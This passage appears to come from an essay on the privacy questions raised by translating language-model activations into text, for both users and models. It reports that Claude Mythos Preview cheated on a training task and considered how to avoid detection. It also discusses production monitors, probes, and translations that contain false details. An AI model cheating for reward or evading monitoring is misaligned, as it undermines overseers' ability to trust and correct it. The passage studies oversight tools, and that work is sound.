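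The translations also sometimes mention details that users never stated, such as their gender or occupation, which the model inferred from context. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian, and the translations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. An employee who read such a translation would learn what the model had guessed about the user, whether or not the guess was right.

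Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking the model whether it had been in a test, but preferred to translate its activations, partly because a model might not answer honestly. The choice matters on Menges's account because a model that answers could be the source of what the researchers learn. Translating activations is useful for safety because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but for the same reason it would deprive a model of source control if the model had any.

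The translations are also evidence about whether a model wants to conceal anything. Anthropic says that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translations showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. If that was a real intention, it could meet Asgarinia's condition. It could also have been only a strategy for getting the reward, much as a chess program can conceal a trap without having any interest in keeping its calculations private.

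All of this depends on accurate translations, and the translations often contain false statements. One described a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the original text. Claims about general themes were more reliable than those about specific details, and claims that recurred at several points were more likely to be true. On the access account, an engineer may therefore not gain a well-founded belief about the model or the user from a single sentence, but she might from a recurring theme. An invented detail reveals nothing about the user, though it could still harm him if someone believed it.

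In May 2026 the tool needed too much compute to run on everything, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each list of activations. At 300 tokens per list, translating every token of a 1,000-token conversation would take 300,000 tokens. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running monitors based on tools of this kind in production, although the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Translating only what a probe has flagged is one way to reduce the compute. In the example, the probe flags 1,090 conversations, about 1,000 of them harmless.

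A company could also have the grader pass on only a "yes" or "no", so that its engineers learned no more than they would from a probe. Whether that protects the user and the model depends again on what language models understand. If they understand nothing, the answer is all that anyone learns. If they do understand, the grader still learns the private content, even though it reports only the answer.
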